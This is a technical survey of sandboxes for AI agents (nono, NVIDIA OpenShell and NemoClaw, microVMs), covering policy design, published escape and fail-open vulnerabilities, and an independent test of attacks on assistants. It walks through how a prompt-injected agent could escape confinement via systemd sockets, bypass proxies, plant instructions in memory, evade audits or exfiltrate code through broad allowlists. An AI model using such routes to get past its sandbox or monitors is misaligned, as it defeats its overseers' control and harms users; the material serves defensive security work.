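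A policy can let Git read the repository and a few trusted settings files. It can let `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, use a GitHub token that the rest of the session doesn't have. It can also set separate rules for when one tool calls another. For example, Git often starts `ssh` to send changes to a server, so the policy can allow `ssh` when Git starts it and block it when the agent calls it directly.

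This is safer than nono's old list of forbidden commands, which an agent could get around by renaming a program. A renamed copy of `gh` now runs in the agent's own sandbox and doesn't get the token. This works as long as the agent can't replace the copy of `gh` that the broker starts.

Controlled tools are deputies in Hardy's sense, because they have permissions that the agent lacks and they act on its instructions. The policy therefore has to restrict both what the agent can ask a tool to do and what the tool can access. Git is a difficult case because it can run hooks from the project. If the agent can write a hook that runs inside Git's sandbox, the hook gets Git's permissions.

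### The README's policy for `gh`

The README includes a policy meant to let an agent look at issues in nono's own repository and do nothing else on GitHub. It has four main parts:

- The credential entry names a token in the system keychain, in the place where `gh` itself stores it after a login. The proxy adds this token only to requests to `api.github.com`, while `gh` gets a stand-in in the variable where it normally looks for a token.
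- The invocation rules refuse every `gh` command by default. They allow commands that begin with `issue list` or `issue view`.
- The file rules let `gh` read the current directory. They don't let it write there.
- The endpoint rules refuse every request made with the token by default. They allow `GET` requests to paths under the repository's issues.

The login that `gh` stores can usually change every repository the developer works on. The policy leaves the token as it is and restricts how `gh` can use it. Different layers stop different attempts to go further:

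| Attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent asks `gh` to create an issue | The invocation rules refuse it before `gh` starts |
| The agent asks `gh` to list the issues of another repository | The invocation rules allow it, because the command begins with `issue list`, but the proxy refuses the request because the path is wrong |
| A faulty or malicious version of `gh` tries to close an issue while listing issues | The proxy refuses it because the method isn't `GET` |
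| `gh` tries to change a file in the project | The kernel refuses it |
| The agent writes its own program to contact GitHub | The program doesn't have the token, and the session's network rules decide whether it can reach GitHub at all |

The invocation rules therefore block an ordinary attempt to write to GitHub. The endpoint rules are the stronger barrier because they apply to the request `gh` sends, while the invocation rules only check what the agent asked `gh` to do.

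Taken literally, however, the endpoint rules in this example would refuse the request that `gh issue list` normally sends, so the permitted command would fail. `gh` normally fetches issues through GraphQL, a query system in which reads and writes are both `POST` requests to the same path, and the contents of the request determine which it is.

Allowing `POST` requests to the GraphQL path would make the command work, but the proxy could then no longer distinguish reads from writes by method and path. Unless it also examined the query, only the invocation rules would prevent the agent from writing. With a read-only token, which VSHN recommends, GitHub would refuse the write even if every check on the developer's machine allowed it. Using such a token with nono makes the token hard to steal and means that little damage can be done with it.

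For the agent to open the pull request for the failing test, the policy would need a command for creating pull requests, a matching endpoint rule, and a token with write access. Git would need its own policy to push the branch first. Somebody has to work this out before the agent starts.

### What it costs to write a policy

Niklas found that even a simple profile would take more than five minutes to write, and used two AI models to help build a web-style wizard that lets people click through nono's options and built-in groups. In fingon.iki.fi's *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, the developer with the unusual Go caches also gives every agent session read access to three Git settings files. With tool sandboxing, only Git would need that access, but he would have to write and maintain a policy for Git.

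When a team wants one policy to cover all its work, that policy can allow far more than most projects need. The network allowlist in VSHN's profile has about 150 entries, including package registries for more than a dozen programming languages, several competing AI services and the download sites of many Linux distributions. Few projects need more than a small part of this. One entry allows every address under `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage, so an attacker could receive stolen files at a permitted address. Under this profile, the agent in the running example might not be able to read the cloud key, but it could send out the project's source code.

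The profile also lets the agent read the directory where `gh` keeps its settings. On a machine without a working keychain, `gh` stores its login there in plain text, so the agent could read the engineer's ordinary token, which has wider permissions, as well as the read-only token that VSHN provided.

VSHN's list is still better than no list, since it blocks access to the company's internal systems and to any server outside the permitted domains. But VSHN also says the sandbox lets engineers safely turn off Claude Code's permission prompts. With the prompts off, the setup depends more on its network rule, which is broad and one of its weaker parts.

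Per-tool policies suit large organisations such as Datadog better than lone developers, because one team can write them for many users. James Carnegie, a security engineer at Datadog, told Help Net Security that nono was the only sandbox to give the company both detailed rules for each command and credential management that suited its existing tools. This is the opinion of one satisfied customer.

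### The profile registry

nono's registry distributes ready-made policies in packs. A pack can contain profiles, groups of rules, instructions for the agent and plugins with executable scripts. When nono installs a pack, it can also create links, write files and add entries to the agent's own configuration. nono's source code for version 0.63.0 restricts installation to a fixed set of such actions and records them so that nono can undo them later.

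Pack installation happens outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions. If a pack adds a hook to an agent's ordinary configuration, the hook may also run, unsandboxed, in sessions the user starts without nono.

nono requires publishers to sign their packs through Sigstore, using a method that leaves them no long-term signing key to protect. OpenSSF's *build provenance for all package registries* explains the procedure. The publisher's automated build creates a temporary pair of keys and proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate service. The service issues a certificate that records where the build came from. The build signs the files, discards the private key and enters a signed statement about the build in a public log.

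Before installing a pack, nono checks the signature and compares the hash of every downloaded file with the signed list. It also checks that the publisher's account name on the code-hosting site matches the name in the registry. An attacker who broke into the registry therefore couldn't simply replace a nolabs profile with their own. A pack also can't replace nono's built-in rule groups, such as the one that protects credentials.

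When updating a pack, nono checks that the new version came from the same repository and build process as the old one, unless the user forces the installation. People may do that for ordinary reasons, such as reinstalling a damaged pack or updating one they had pinned to a particular version. Even then, nono checks the publisher's account name, so the risk is limited to other repositories and build processes under that account.

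The comparison also can't be made the first time somebody installs a pack, because there is no earlier install to compare with. This affected existing users when nolabs moved its packs from the name `always-further` to `nolabs-ai`. The README told them to remove the old packs and install the new ones, which nono treats as different packages. Users therefore had to rely on the project's announcement that the new name belonged to the same publisher.

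A valid signature shows where a pack came from, but not whether its rules are sensible. If VSHN signed its profile, the allowlist would be just as broad. User research by OpenSSF suggests that people can easily confuse the two, since most participants who saw the label "trusted publisher" assumed that the registry or another organisation was vouching for the package. Anyone who installs a nono pack should still read its network allowlist, its exceptions for protected files and the changes it makes to the agent's configuration, and read them again when an update changes them. nono can keep a pack at its current version, which lets the user choose when to update and review the changes.

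## nono's limits, published vulnerabilities and maturity

Careful review of a profile can't remove the risks that nono doesn't try to control. The project acknowledges several of these. The most serious is that a confined agent shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. Every file and network rule depends on that kernel, so a flaw in it could give a hostile program access to the whole machine, including other users' files. Wang and Zheng also leave this threat out of scope for Sandlock.

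nono also puts no cap on processor time, memory or disk space. A faulty test that writes an endless log file can fill the developer's disk without ever leaving the allowed directory. Linux has resource controls that would prevent this, and containers routinely use them, but a developer who wants them has to set them up separately from nono.

Another stated limit is covert channels, which carry information through the side effects of ordinary activity. For example, a confined program could encode a secret by alternating between heavy and light processor use, and a program outside the sandbox could read the pattern by timing its own work. Such channels tend to be slow and need a cooperating program to receive the data. An attacker who controls a coding agent usually has easier options, such as putting the secret in a pull request.

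nono has a small check-to-use gap when it starts. It works out where each allowed path leads before the kernel rules take effect, and another program could change the path in between. The new agent can't do this because it isn't running yet, but an agent in another session might be able to if the two sessions share a folder. An older version of nono's README advertises running several agents in parallel.

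The project also warns that the agent can use everything inside an allowed folder, and that the sandbox is only as good as its policy. The warning about policy has mattered most in practice. Every vulnerability published so far was a mistake in nono's own rules or in the code that reads and applies them, rather than a kernel flaw or a covert channel.

### The limits at launch

nono had about 2,000 lines of code when Hinds launched it in February 2026, and the limits he listed then were mostly missing features.

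| Limit in February 2026 | What has changed |
|---|---|
| On macOS, the agent could read every file | Closed: profiles now limit reading on macOS too |
| nono could block the whole network but couldn't choose between hosts | Closed by version 0.10.0, which had a proxy that filtered by host |
| Landlock could not restrict UDP | Landlock can do so from Linux 7.2, but nono's Landlock code in version 0.57.0 used nothing newer than Linux 6.12 |
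| nono did not filter system calls | Partly closed: nono uses seccomp to pass some calls to its supervisor |
| nono did not run on Windows | Partly closed: it runs inside WSL2 |

According to the older README, about 84% of nono's features worked on WSL2. Hinds told Help Net Security that enforcement on native Windows was "under active research".

Version 0.10.0 of nono removed the host filter's built-in list of blocked private network addresses, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *always-further/nono v0.10.0*. Companies that keep their own package servers on an internal network need to reach such addresses. But users may not expect that if an allowed name points to an internal machine, the filter no longer blocks the connection for that reason, while Codex's proxy does block it.

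nono's developers had to add a proxy, a supervisor, policy files and a registry to remove the limits the tool had in February. Four of the five vulnerabilities described below are in code that handles those additions.

### CVE-2026-47128: a service outside the sandbox

The remaining vulnerability dates from the earliest versions. Until version 0.55.0, nono's Linux policies left both path-based and abstract Unix sockets open. OSV's *GHSA-27vp-2mmc-vmh3* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the result as a complete escape from the sandbox. A confined process could contact the user's own copy of systemd, which starts and manages background services on most Linux systems. systemd runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions and starts other programs on request, so it could act for the agent as a confused deputy.

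This undermines Hinds's assurance, written as decodebytes soon after the launch, that an agent's scripts could not escape. Child processes inherit the sandbox's restrictions, but a program that systemd starts is systemd's child, not the agent's. In the running example, an agent following the planted instruction could have reached the cloud key this way, even though its profile gave it no access to the key.

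Hinds first published the advisory on 17 May 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-47128*. In a note in the advisory, the maintainer calls the flaw serious because a hijacked agent could use it for destructive actions, but adds that an attacker gained only the permissions of the person who had started nono, with no administrator rights or access to other users' accounts. The flaw affected the command-line tool and the profiles supplied with it. The maintainer says it did not affect the core library or the versions for other programming languages, because they come without policies.

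That is a fair description of where the mistake was, but other products built on the library may have had the same gap if their own policies overlooked sockets, because the library restricts only what the application configures it to restrict.

The maintainer attributes the vulnerability to "incomplete mediation" of access to local sockets, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access. Version 0.55.0 fixes the vulnerability. On kernels older than Linux 7.1, Landlock has no rule for path-based sockets, so nono has to block them another way, such as with seccomp.

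#### A disputable score

The flaw scores 6.1 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity. The score combines several ratings, including how far an attacker could damage data (high), interrupt services (low) and read confidential information (none). The confidentiality rating is hard to accept, because the advisory describes a process outside the sandbox with network access and the user's permissions, and such a process could read the cloud key and send it elsewhere. Changing only that rating to high would raise the score to 7.3, which counts as high.

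NIST's *CVE-2026-47128 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, had no separate assessment when NIST last revised it in late July, so a company deciding how urgently to update had only the advisory's score.

The flaw reached the official catalogue two months after Hinds's advisory. OSV's *CVE-2026-47128* (2026), which lists more than 60 affected releases, dates the official record to 20 July. A security team that watched only that catalogue could have run a vulnerable version for those two months without a warning.

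### Four cases of failing open

Three advisories followed in June 2026 for nono-py, the library that lets Python programs use nono. Another, in July, concerned how the command-line tool handles packs.

| Advisory | Affected versions | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-72w7-mf9g-733p | nono-py 0.9.0 and later | 0.10.1 | 6.4 |
| GHSA-m8j6-rc5x-wv36 | All earlier versions of nono-py | 0.10.1 | 5.2 |
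| GHSA-9j7f-3r4p-pwh6 | All earlier versions of nono-py | 0.11.0 | 5.2 |
| GHSA-hc4m-q9jh-xw4j | All earlier versions of the command-line tool | 0.61.3 | 6.6 |

GitLab's *GHSA-72w7-mf9g-733p* (2026) concerns the mode in which a confined program may connect only to nono's proxy. On kernels too old for Landlock's network rules, nono's core code uses seccomp notifications instead and relies on the calling program to run a supervisor that answers them. nono-py did not run that supervisor, so a confined program could bypass the proxy and connect directly to an outside server. The setting that blocks all network access was unaffected, and it still refused TCP connections in a test on Linux 6.1.

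GitLab's *GHSA-m8j6-rc5x-wv36* (2026) covers two mistakes in how nono-py read policies. nono-py turned a policy's list of permitted domains into proxy settings but did not restrict the confined program to the proxy, so the list applied only to programs that used the proxy. nono-py also ignored unrecognised fields in policy files, so if a developer misspelled the name of a restriction, nono-py dropped the restriction without an error message.

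Ordinary software often ignores unknown fields so that an old version of a program can read a file written for a newer one. The worst outcome is usually that a new feature doesn't work. In a sandbox, an unknown field may be what keeps the agent off the network, so an old version should refuse to run if it finds one.

GitLab's *GHSA-9j7f-3r4p-pwh6* (2026) describes a flaw in which the proxy treated an empty list of permitted hosts as permission to reach any host except cloud metadata addresses. For example, the developer of a Python application might use the proxy only to add a key to requests for a model provider. They would set up that one route, confine the agent to the proxy and leave the list empty, expecting the proxy to refuse everything else. The agent could then open a tunnel through the proxy to almost any server on the internet, and possibly to internal ones. Since version 0.11.0,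 developers who want to allow every host have to do so explicitly.

The July advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-hc4m-q9jh-xw4j* (2026), is about the two records that nono uses to verify an installed pack: an entry in a list of installed packs and a file with the pack's signature information. nono correctly refused a pack that had the signature file but no entry in the list, but if both were missing, it could load the pack without verifying it. An attacker would first need to be able to change files in the user's own configuration directory, which makes an attack less likely, but anyone with that access could delete both records to avoid the check.

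In all these cases, the software granted permission because a supervisor, a recognised field, a host name or a signature was missing. The socket flaw was similar, because no rule covered sockets and Landlock doesn't restrict anything a ruleset leaves out. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, because the agent works normally and nobody has a reason to look for them.

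Reading the policy would not have revealed most of these faults, because the software often misapplied a correct policy. A developer can find them by trying something the policy forbids and checking whether it fails, and repeating the test after each update and on each kernel in use.

The scores are also inconsistent. The three Python advisories treat bypassing the sandbox's rules as crossing a security boundary, which raises a CVSS score. The socket advisory does not, and its stated reason is that the attacker stays within the user's own permissions. As a result, the socket flaw, which allows a complete escape, has a lower published score than a network rule that failed only on older kernels. If the socket flaw were rated like the Python flaws, with confidentiality set to high, it would score 8.7.

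### How much is "structurally impossible"

nono's library documentation for version 0.74.0 still describes a sandbox in which unauthorised operations are "structurally impossible". The phrase dates from the project's first weeks, and none of the five advisories reports a case in which the kernel failed to enforce a rule it had received.

These flaws arose before the rules reached the kernel, or in parts of nono that the kernel doesn't control. nono's policies gave the kernel no rule for sockets, and older kernels don't support Landlock network rules. The misspelled restriction never reached the kernel. With the empty host list, the kernel did confine the agent to the proxy, but the proxy runs outside the sandbox and forwarded the agent's traffic. Checking a pack's signature doesn't involve the kernel's access rules.

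The slogan is therefore true, barring kernel flaws, if "unauthorised" means anything that the kernel's active rules forbid, and even that is a better guarantee than a written instruction to the model. But the five advisories are counterexamples if the word means anything that the user intended to forbid. Users are likely to read it that way, since they choose a profile and rarely see the kernel rules that nono makes from it. The code that translates the profile into those rules can have bugs, like any other software.

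### Running nono inside another boundary

To address the shared kernel, the project suggests running nono inside a virtual machine or a hardened container. This is slightly at odds with nono's README, which presents not needing either one as an advantage. A developer who adds one on a laptop loses some of that convenience, but companies usually run server software in containers already, so there they would be adding nono to an existing setup.

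Kubernetes has a worked example that uses nono with Agent Sandbox, its project for managing isolated environments for agents. The agent runs in a pod, which is a group of one or more containers. The container software or a microVM separates the pod from the rest of the cluster, and nono limits what the agent and its tools can do inside the pod. An attacker who takes over the agent would have to get past nono's limits to use the pod's secrets, and past the pod's boundary to reach anything outside it.

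In the example, the agent investigates an invented payments incident by fetching logs with a command-line tool called LogCLI. nono's policy permits one exact query. Automated tests then check the layers separately:

- When the agent changes the query's arguments, nono refuses to start LogCLI.
- When the agent runs a different LogCLI command that the argument rules permit, the tool starts, but the proxy refuses its request because the policy allows only one address on the log server.
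- When the agent runs the permitted query, it gets the log entry.

These tests check whether forbidden actions succeed, and this kind of check could have caught the Python flaws. They cover only one tool and one query, with placeholder keys and a log server that doesn't require a login, so they demonstrate the arrangement but don't test it rigorously.

The default version of the example does not solve the shared-kernel problem. Ordinary containers use the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat both nono and the container. Kata Containers addresses this by running each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and nono works with Kata's standard configuration. nono also works in Firecracker microVMs if their kernel has Landlock switched on. It doesn't yet work with gVisor, Google's container sandbox, which handles system calls in its own program and lacks the ones Landlock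 needs. nono's developers are working with the gVisor team to add them. If Landlock is missing, nono does not run.

An outer boundary would have considerably limited the damage from the socket flaw. A service inside a virtual machine can open only the files in that machine, and a developer who followed the example would not have put a personal home directory there. The boundary would have helped less with the flaws in network rules, because an agent that gets past nono's allowlist can still send out any source code or customer data it was working on, unless the outer layer has its own allowlist. A container or virtual machine can also cap memory and processor use, which addresses another of nono's stated limits.

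The example also improves on the ordinary audit log by having the supervisor sign the record of each completed session with a short-lived key that the agent cannot reach. Anyone with the matching public key can check the record later. The instructions recommend keeping finished records in external storage, where nobody can alter them.

### From early alpha towards 1.0

The docs.rs page for *nono-rs 0.2.3*, one of the first releases, warns that the software is an early alpha without a comprehensive security audit or peer review, and advises against using it in production. The README from around version 0.37.0, preserved in the consultancy TNG's copy of the project, still described nono as an early alpha that had not been audited for production use.

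The current README has dropped the warning. It describes nono as approaching version 1.0, with few further changes expected to the interfaces other programs depend on, and claims that engineers at some of the world's largest technology companies use it in their own work or to run agents in production. It mentions no audit, and no independent audit appears to have been published. The README now displays an OpenSSF best-practices badge, for which projects certify themselves by answering questions about how they work.

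A 1.0 release would not be evidence that nono's rules are complete either. By convention, it would mean that the interface will stay stable, which helps companies that build on nono. Between late spring and the end of August 2026, nono went from version 0.54 to 0.74. That pace brings quick fixes, but also new code that no outside reviewer has examined. A team that pins nono to one version to avoid unexpected changes also has to watch for security fixes.

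The available figures show interest in the project. By July 2026 it had more than 3,100 GitHub stars and over 80 contributors, according to Help Net Security, which also reports users in large enterprises and regulated industries. Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, counted 1,791 installations over 30 days when version 0.54.0 was current. That was the last version with the socket flaw, which affected only Linux. The Homebrew count leaves out people who installed nono in other ways and doesn't show whether anyone kept using it. Stars are even weaker evidence of use, because people give them to projects they have never run.

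GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Nono-Cli package* (2026) lists only the socket flaw and the pack flaw for the command-line tool. The short list is mildly encouraging, but without an audit it could also mean that few people have looked for flaws. It doesn't cover nono-py, which has its own version numbers and advisories, so a company that uses nono through Python has to follow both sets of advisories.

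## NVIDIA OpenShell: confining assistants that run continuously

A coding session normally ends when the developer's task is done, but an assistant such as OpenClaw may run for months. Pirch and colleagues describe its loop as infinite. The assistant waits for an event (a message, a notice from a web service or a timer going off), handles it and goes back to waiting.

The attacker in the pull-request example had to get text into the project, whereas anyone who knows the address can send text to an assistant that handles email. Assistants usually restrict who can give them instructions by chat, but these restrictions don't cover the emails and web pages the assistants read.

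The assistant also keeps notes between conversations, and its runtime adds the relevant ones to the model's context when the next event arrives. An instruction planted in those notes can take effect weeks later, when nobody remembers the email it came from. Settings and installed skills persist too. Permissions build up, because each new job adds an account or a website and people rarely remove the old ones. When the assistant runs overnight, there is probably nobody to answer a permission prompt.

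NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026 to confine agents that run continuously. TweakTown quotes Kari Briski, a vice-president at the company, as saying it was meant for "any long-running autonomous agent" and was not only a response to OpenClaw's security problems. OpenShell runs each agent in a container, a microVM or a Kubernetes pod. A gateway outside these sandboxes manages them, and a supervisor checks each agent's network requests.

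NVIDIA's NemoClaw uses OpenShell to run particular assistants, including OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes. It supplies a container image with the assistant already configured, plus network rules for common services. It doesn't modify OpenClaw.

### The four controlled areas

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* covers four areas. The kernel enforces the rules for two of them, files and processes, and the operator (the person responsible for the assistant) has to rebuild the sandbox to change those rules. The supervisor enforces the rules for the other two, so new rules can take effect while the assistant runs.

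| Area | Mechanism | Default | How the operator changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock | The agent can read system directories, write to its working and temporary directories, and open nothing else | Destroy and recreate the sandbox |
| Processes | An account without administrator powers, plus seccomp | OpenShell blocks system calls that could help a program escape or spy on others | Recreate the sandbox to change the account; the seccomp filter is fixed |
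| Network | A proxy in the supervisor | The agent can't contact anything | Update the rules on the running sandbox |
| Access to the model | The proxy adds the key to approved requests | The agent can't use any model provider | Attach or detach a provider on the running sandbox |

In the version of OpenShell that NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* (2026) describes, the default setting for file rules, `best_effort`, logged a warning and continued without enforcing them if the kernel didn't support Landlock. OpenShell now refuses to start unless it can enforce a basic set of Landlock rules that hide its private files from the agent. The operator's additional file rules still default to `best_effort`, but a stricter setting, `hard_requirement`, makes OpenShell refuse to start if it can't apply them in full. The stricter setting seems the right choice for an unattended assistant, because a warning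 in the log may go unread.

NemoClaw adds its own process controls. The Hermes edition of NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* lists a cap of 512 processes, which nono doesn't have, and an image without compilers. If the container software doesn't allow the cap, NemoClaw logs a warning and runs without it.

A program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to anything. With Docker, for instance, OpenShell turns off the container's networking and leaves only a private socket to the supervisor.

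Each network rule names a host, a port and the programs that may use them. OpenShell identifies a program by its real location on disk and a hash of its contents, which it records the first time the program runs. If someone replaces the program, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection. NemoClaw uses this to let only Git contact `github.com`.

This works less well for interpreters, which are programs that run scripts. The assistants that NemoClaw supports run on Python and Node.js. A rule that allows Node.js also allows every script Node.js runs, including one the assistant has just written. A rule can also cover any program that an allowed program starts.

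The proxy can filter by method and path, as nono's does, and it can also inspect GraphQL requests. An operator could therefore let `gh` read issues but not create them, which filtering by method and path alone can't do.

### From a blocked connection to an approval

Suppose an OpenClaw assistant handles a shop's email, and a message arrives overnight with a link to a supplier's price list. No rule allows the assistant to connect to the link's host.

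1. The assistant starts a download program, which tries to connect to the host. OpenShell passes the request to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the host, the port and the program with the sandbox's rules. It finds no match and blocks the connection.
3. The request appears in OpenShell's terminal display. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* (2026), the operator sees the host, the port and the program, along with the method and path if they are available.
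4. The operator approves or denies the request. A denial leaves the host blocked. An approval adds it to the sandbox's rules, so later attempts to reach it can succeed.

If nobody is at the terminal, the connection stays blocked and the assistant can't get the price list until morning. That is sensible for a link from a stranger, but it would be a nuisance if the assistant needed the site for its regular work.

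The approval covers the destination, not just the download that prompted it. NVIDIA gives the example of a content delivery network, a service that hosts files for many unrelated customers. An operator who approves the network so the assistant can download one file also lets it fetch anything else stored there.

NVIDIA's guides are inconsistent about how long an approval lasts. The page on approving requests says an approval ends when the sandbox stops. The newer *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* says approvals last through restarts until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox.

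That may be a few hours for a coding agent but a year for an assistant, and by then the assistant's rules include every host that anyone has approved during the year. A planted instruction can use all of them. Recreating the sandbox clears the approvals, but it can also destroy the assistant's memory and chat sessions unless the operator saves them first, so operators have a reason to put it off. If they save the memory and restore it, any instruction planted there is restored too.

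### Why the gateway holds the model key

An assistant contacts its model many times a day, so if its API key were kept in the sandbox, a hijacked assistant could read it at any time. An attacker who stole the key could keep using it elsewhere until someone noticed the charges.

In the original design, the assistant sends its model requests to a local address, `inference.local`, and never receives the key. The gateway adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. NVIDIA's *Configure Inference Routing* explains that the operator sets the provider, the model and a time limit for each request. The operator can also switch providers without rebuilding the sandbox.

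Newer versions of OpenShell also let the assistant use the provider's normal address with a placeholder key, much like nono's phantom token. The proxy replaces the placeholder only for the hosts, ports and paths that the provider's profile allows. NemoClaw uses this method for most of the hosted providers it supports and keeps `inference.local` for some others.

NVIDIA warns operators not to get around this by adding a model provider to the ordinary network rules. The assistant could then contact the provider with a stolen key or one written into a malicious program, and OpenShell would no longer track its usage. If the key belonged to an attacker, the assistant could send private data to the attacker's account, as happened with Cowork.

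As with nono, a hijacked assistant can still use the model without seeing the key, and NVIDIA notes that unattended agents can run up costs. The provider still receives whatever the assistant puts in its requests. NVIDIA recommends running a model locally with the program Ollama for sensitive work, and suggests its own paid service for general use.

### Defaults and settings that weaken the limits

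By default, OpenShell enforces its rules on which hosts the assistant can contact, but not its rules on methods and paths. In the default `audit` mode, the proxy logs requests that break the method and path rules but still forwards them. An operator who allows only reading on a site may therefore wrongly believe that the assistant can't delete anything there. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to check that the rules fit the assistant's normal work, and then switching to `enforce`. That is reasonable for a supervised trial, but if the operator forgets to switch, the proxy will keep forwarding requests that the rules forbid, including harmful ones.

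NemoClaw's ready-made rules for particular services can also allow more than their names suggest. According to NVIDIA, the GitHub rules let the agent read and write repositories and issues, and the Telegram rules let it message any chat that its bot account can reach. The rules for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, let the agent install any package and don't inspect the requests.

The broadest option is the Personal tier, which lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address on ports 80 and 443, the usual ports for web traffic. This includes private addresses, so the assistant may be able to reach other devices on the operator's network. OpenShell doesn't check the host name or content of these connections, or prompt the operator about them. NVIDIA says to use this tier only with "trusted prompts and data". An assistant that reads email from strangers doesn't meet that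 condition, but the tier's name makes people who want a personal assistant the most likely to choose it.

For always-on assistants, NVIDIA instead recommends keeping the defaults, adding no ready-made rules, approving each new destination by hand, and watching the terminal for unexpected requests. This is safer, but someone has to keep watch, which people run always-on assistants to avoid. A more realistic approach is to watch closely for the first week or two, write narrow rules for the sites the assistant turns out to need, and leave everything else blocked.

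### An independent test of NemoClaw

Pirch and colleagues tested attacks on NemoClaw, OpenClaw and two other assistants in May 2026. They ran each one in its own virtual machine, restored it to a clean state before every test, and used a monitor in the kernel to check whether the attack had worked. They used the recommended settings where they could and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts.

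All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw on its own. NemoClaw stopped five of them.

| Target | Attacks that NemoClaw stopped | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's software and keys | Overwriting its code, changing its configuration, reading secrets from environment variables, collecting stored credentials | Extracting its standing instructions |
| Communication | Fetching arbitrary web pages | Sending messages to people the attacker chose |
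| Users, skills and memory | None | Reading another user's data, altering it, listing other users' accounts, reading another skill's log, writing to the assistant's memory |
| Commands and logs | None | Injecting extra commands, running newly downloaded code, changing log files, evading a security audit |

The five it stopped are the ones a sandbox around the whole assistant should stop. Most of the others took place inside that sandbox, where no boundary separates different users' conversations, the skills and the memory. The messages went out through a chat service that the network rules had to allow. For an assistant that serves several people, exposing one user's data to another is probably the most serious result, and no OpenShell file or network rule can fix it while they share one assistant. Giving each person a separate sandbox would help.

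NemoClaw was about two months old at the time, so later versions may do better. Five of the attacks, including the one on memory, required the user to install a malicious skill first. The tests used direct attacks rather than long chains of them, so they provide little evidence of how hard it would be to break out of OpenShell itself. No one appears to have published an independent audit of OpenShell.

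*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a small sandbox for coding agents and calls OpenShell the "closest mature peer" to it. Winninger considers OpenShell broader and better tested in everything except inspecting the content of messages, but did not test OpenShell and was comparing it with a prototype made of short scripts.

### Published flaws and maturity

By the end of August 2026, vuln.today's *Openshell* listed six vulnerabilities in OpenShell. Two have a severity score of 9.9 out of 10:

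- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) records a sandbox escape on Linux. OpenShell looked for something it needed in a location that an attacker could influence. The flaw affects versions up to 0.0.33.
- CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface that creates sandboxes. It checked requests against a list of forbidden inputs, and the list was incomplete, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such lists.

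CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes a third flaw, which scored 8.5. An attacker could bypass the path rules by writing a web address in a certain way, so even an operator who had switched to `enforce` was not fully protected.

These scores are much higher than the 6.1 for nono's socket flaw, partly because NVIDIA counted its escape as crossing a security boundary, while nono's maintainer did not count the socket flaw that way.

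By August, NemoClaw was already using OpenShell 0.0.101, so anyone who had kept up to date was no longer affected by the first flaw. But an assistant set up in OpenShell's first months and never updated could still have been exposed. Continuous running makes this more likely, because updating interrupts a service that people rely on.

In June 2026, NVIDIA described OpenShell on PyPI, a package index, as "Alpha software" for one developer in one environment and told users to expect rough edges. The version list in NVIDIA's *Tutorials* had reached 0.1.8 by mid-November. NVIDIA's *Installation* covers Linux, macOS and Kubernetes, and says the native Windows version is not ready for production use.

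NemoClaw can lag behind these releases. Its December guide still refers to OpenShell 0.0.116, so an assistant installed through NemoClaw may lack protections that the current OpenShell documentation describes, possibly including the compulsory Landlock rules. Operators should check which version of OpenShell is running before relying on these protections.

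## MicroVM sandboxes: Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel

OpenShell can run an agent in a microVM, and nono's developers suggest running nono inside a virtual machine so that the agent doesn't share the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, a project by Dimitrios Prasakis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, use a virtual machine as their main boundary and run it on the developer's own computer.

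### What a separate kernel changes

With Landlock, Seatbelt or an ordinary container, the agent's programs make their system calls to the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole computer. In a virtual machine, a separate guest kernel handles the calls and controls only the memory, disk and devices that the host has given the virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel can take over the virtual machine, but that alone doesn't give access to the developer's home directory.

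To reach the host directly, the attacker would need another flaw, most likely in the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the virtual machine and provides its virtual hardware. A microVM offers only a few simple devices, which leaves less code to attack. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) bases his security argument on this design. He notes that Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, and that hosted agent sandboxes such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs.

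The attacker may not have to defeat the monitor. A coding agent needs the project's files, a network connection and a way to log in to its model provider, and the host has to supply all three. Each is a route through the boundary, so the protection depends on the code that handles these routes as well as on the monitor.

A separate kernel also gives the agent more freedom inside the sandbox. Prasakis assumes that an agent made hostile by a planted instruction or the model's own error has full administrator rights in the virtual machine. The agent can therefore install system packages and change settings without asking the developer. If it ruins the system, the developer can delete the virtual machine and start another.

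### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

| Method | What handles the agent's system calls | What an attacker has to defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | A program that imitates a Linux kernel | That program, and then the limits on what it can ask of the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | A Linux kernel of its own | The virtual machine monitor, or something the host shares with the virtual machine |

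gVisor is a compromise between the other two. It doesn't have to start a virtual machine, but it adds work to each system call, which can slow down programs that open many files. It also lacks some Linux features, such as Landlock.

MicroVMs may not start much more slowly than containers, despite virtual machines' reputation for slow starts. Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) reports Docker's claim that its cloud sandboxes start in the "low hundreds of milliseconds". These sandboxes are microVMs that run on Docker's servers and keep working after the developer's laptop shuts down, so the figure may not apply to microVMs on a laptop. Wang and Zheng measured around a quarter of a second for an ordinary Docker container on a modest computer, but the two figures come from different machines.

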